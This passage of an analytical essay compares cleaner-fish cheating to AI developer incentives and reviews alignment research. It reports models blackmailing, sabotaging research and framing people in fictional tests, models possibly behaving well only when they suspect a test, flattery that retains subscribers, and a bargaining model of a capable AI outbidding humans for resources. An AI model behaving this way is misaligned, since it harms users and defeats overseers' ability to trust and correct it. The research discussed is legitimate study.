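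Bluestreaks normally get more than 99% of their food from clients. Dunkley, Ward and colleagues found a possible exception in a lagoon on the Great Barrier Reef that is cut off from the sea for half of each tidal cycle (*To clean or not to clean*, 2020). In March 2018, they made 179 observations of up to 20 minutes each at 19 cleaning stations, and saw cleaners peck at a branching coral in 43% of the observations. Adults spent more than half their time wandering away from their stations, which bluestreaks elsewhere rarely do, and juveniles that cleaned less often were more likely to peck at coral. Juveniles were also more likely than adults to bite clients, although adults usually bite more.

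Dunkley and colleagues conclude that the mutualism may be breaking down there. But they watched one site for one month and had no earlier records or comparison reef, so they can't show that it used to work better. They also didn't count the available clients, and a shortage of clients might explain both the wandering and the pecking. They don't know what the cleaners got from the coral either.

The age difference also fits poorly with the idea that other food encourages cheating. Adults pecked at coral more than juveniles did but bit clients less. Juveniles may have bitten clients because they were short of food. A better test would give cleaners in a tank a steady supply of food they like less than prawn, beside a plate that the experimenter removes when they eat prawn from it. If having other food makes the threat of losing the plate less effective, these cleaners should eat more prawn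 than cleaners that have only the plate.

### Does a subscription remove the temptation?

With an AI assistant, the developer's temptation to cheat and the model's behaviour can be changed separately. That temptation depends on how the developer earns money. A developer funded entirely by subscriptions has no sponsors, so it has no reason to make its assistant steer users on a sponsor's behalf.

A developer that charges a flat fee still has an incentive to do less work. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and uses $10 of computing. If the developer cuts the computing behind each answer by 30%, it makes $13 a month instead of $10 from each subscriber who stays. The cut raises total profit as long as fewer than about 23% of subscribers leave because of it. Users will notice slow or obviously careless answers, but they may not notice that the assistant checked two sources instead of six.

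A subscription also rewards the developer for renewals, whether or not the assistant helped the subscriber. The developer makes as much money from someone who renews because the assistant always agrees with them as from someone it helped to find a job. It makes more from a subscriber who hardly uses the assistant, because that person pays the same fee and costs less to serve.

Charging for results would bring the two sides' interests closer together, because the seller would no longer gain from padding. But the seller would gain from defining success generously. Intercom, a customer service company, has charged businesses $0.99 for each customer query its AI agent resolves, and it has counted a query as resolved when the customer leaves without asking for more help. Some customers leave because they have given up.

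Even a good business model may protect users only while it brings in enough money, much as the gobies' taste for parasites seems to protect clients only while parasites last. OpenAI added advertising to a business that already had millions of subscribers. Advertising may still affect subscribers who see no advertisements, because they may use the same model as free users. If the developer trains that model to keep free users talking, subscribers get a model with the same habits.

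Subscriptions are still an improvement when users ask what to buy, since a sponsor would have the most to gain from those answers. They help much less with personal advice, because flattering users can also sell subscriptions.

### Training a model's dispositions

A developer can also try to train a model that behaves well even when cheating would be rewarded. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of doing this at Anthropic. The main tests put a model in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of cases.

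The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar opportunities, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained the values behind its choice, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

They got a similar result from a very different set of examples, in which the user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. This set was 1/28 the size of the largest set of test-like cases. Its quality depended heavily on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

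Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%, although the documents did not resemble the test.

The difference matters most outside the original tests. Training on cases like those in the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained to give advice did better both on the tests and in a broader audit. Similarly, a cleaner fish that learns to leave prawn alone on one kind of plate may still bite its clients, but it would treat every client better if it stopped liking mucus. Explaining the reasons for good behaviour to a model seems to work more like changing what the cleaner likes.

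But blackmail and sabotage earn a developer nothing, so these results don't show that the training would prevent profitable cheating. A harder test would be to train the improved model to win sales or approval, as El and Zou did with other models, and see whether it stayed honest. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the documents and stories survived later training by trial and error, which is encouraging, but training that rewards the model for misleading people would be more likely to erode those benefits.

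OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less hopeful result. Between a model's initial training on text and its later training to reason, OpenAI trained it on documents about either well-behaved or misaligned AIs. The misaligned documents made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the reasoning training. The choice of documents made little difference in more realistic chat and agent tests.

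The two companies used different models and documents, so one result doesn't refute the other. But Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher, also urges caution in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warning that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing down its reasoning. That makes it harder to tell whether a model behaves well because of its values or for some other reason, such as suspecting a test.

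### When the stronger partner needs nothing

If dispositions are this hard to train, one alternative is to rely on mutual need. People who expect humans and AI to remain partners often argue that AI will keep needing human work and institutions, and will therefore have to treat people well. Mohseni uses a bargaining model to work out how far this argument holds for AI much more capable than people.

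In the model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share *x* and the AI gets 1 − *x*. The other symbols are:

- *x̄* is the share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going.
- θ is the AI's independence, meaning the fraction of its productivity that it keeps if humans get less than *x̄*. At θ = 0 the AI can do nothing without people, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need them.
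- *x*ₕ is the share that leaves humans exactly as well off as they were before AI.
- κ is the AI's capability, or how much it achieves towards its own goal with each unit of resources when fully productive.

Suppose the AI cares only about its own goal. If it cooperates with people, it achieves κ(1 − *x*). If it keeps everything and does without them, it achieves κθ. It therefore gains from cooperating only if *x* is below 1 − θ. Humans are better off than before only if *x* is above *x*ₕ, and the AI is fully productive only if *x* is at least *x̄*. A share that benefits both sides exists only if

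θ < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*ₕ).

For example, let *x̄* be 0.05 and suppose AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands. In the model, humans then need only a third of the resources to be as well off as before, so *x*ₕ is 1/3 and θ must be below 2/3. If θ is 0.5, a human share of 0.4 benefits both sides, because humans get more than 1/3 and the AI achieves 0.6κ instead of 0.5κ. If θ is 0.8, the AI will give up at most 0.2, which is less than the 1/3 humans need.

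Capability cancels out of this condition, so a very powerful AI that depended on people could still gain by treating them well. But even when a beneficial share exists, people may not get it. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power will offer only the larger of what is needed to keep people working and what they would have if bargaining failed. If failed bargaining would leave people with half of what they had before AI, they could end up with only that half.

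People have a second source of leverage if conflict with them would reduce what the AI can achieve. This is like a client fish chasing a cleaner that cheats, whereas withholding cooperation is like swimming away. Let γ be the loss people can impose, as a fraction of what the AI could achieve with all the resources. Once θ reaches 1, an AI that doesn't care about people will leave them better off than before only if γ is greater than *x*ₕ. If *x*ₕ is 1/3, people would have to threaten more than a third of the AI's potential output. This leverage also shrinks if the AI's output grows faster than the damage people can do.

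### How much alignment would replace it

Mohseni then lets the AI care about people. Its payoff gives weight α to human welfare and 1 − α to its own goal. If it no longer needs people, both sides can be better off than they would be without each other only if α is at least

κ*x*ₕ / (κ*x*ₕ + *b*),

where *b* is human welfare before AI, about 0.63 in the model. With *x*ₕ at 1/3, α must be at least 0.35 when κ is 1, 0.84 when κ is 10 and 0.98 when κ is 100. The exact numbers depend on the units used for each side's welfare, but the trend doesn't. On these assumptions, mutual benefit can't replace alignment, because a more capable AI has to care more about people before it will give up the same share.

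The trend depends on the AI having what Mohseni calls insatiable goals, meaning that extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI relative to their value to people. If the AI's goal can be satisfied, the required alignment need not approach 1. Mohseni also assumes, rather than proves, that as capability grows, AI will need people less and gain bargaining power, and that it will lose less from conflict while people lose more.

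One objection Mohseni answers is that very unequal partnerships can last in nature, as with cells and their mitochondria. Mohseni replies that the stronger partner either still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. When the need ends, the weaker partner can disappear. One single-celled organism lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do their work, and most of America's horses and mules disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

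Another objection is that AI may make the world so rich that supporting people costs almost nothing. Mohseni accepts that this could reduce how much alignment is needed, but an AI that doesn't care about people would still have no reason to spend even that little on them. A third objection is that an independent AI might simply leave people alone. Mohseni agrees that people would then be no worse off. The danger is that an AI with open-ended goals would compete for land, energy and materials, and could outbid people for them without violence.

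The last objection is that laws could protect people. Mohseni replies that laws need an enforcer. If people can no longer impose large enough penalties on AI, the enforcer must be either another AI, whose values then matter, or a restraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

This reply is partly right, but much depends on the model's assumption that an AI without human partners could hold all the resources. If people keep secure ownership of land and power stations, the AI has to buy what it needs and would do much worse without a bargain. The model can represent this as a large loss from conflict, so the disagreement is about whether people could keep that ownership against a far more capable AI, which the algebra doesn't determine.

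### What today's developers still need

Today's assistants are far from this scenario. Much of a developer's revenue comes from people and companies that can stop paying. If all its customers left, the assistant could not keep the business running by itself.

But a developer that needs customers in general doesn't give each customer much leverage. Mohseni also shows that if an AI can get the same input from any of several identical groups, competition between them leaves each group with no more than it would have without a deal. A single subscriber is in a similar position, because the developer can replace one person's $20 a month with another's. A hospital chain with a large contract is harder to replace, and so are thousands of subscribers who act together.

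A developer can also come to depend less on a particular group long before AI is independent of people. One that used to rely on individual subscribers may come to earn most of its money from businesses, governments or advertisers. If individuals bring in only 10% of its revenue, losing a fifth of them costs it 2% of that revenue. Individuals may still benefit from other customers' demands when everyone uses the same model. A business that buys the model to write software will complain if it invents test results, but has little reason to complain if it flatters people who use it for companionship.
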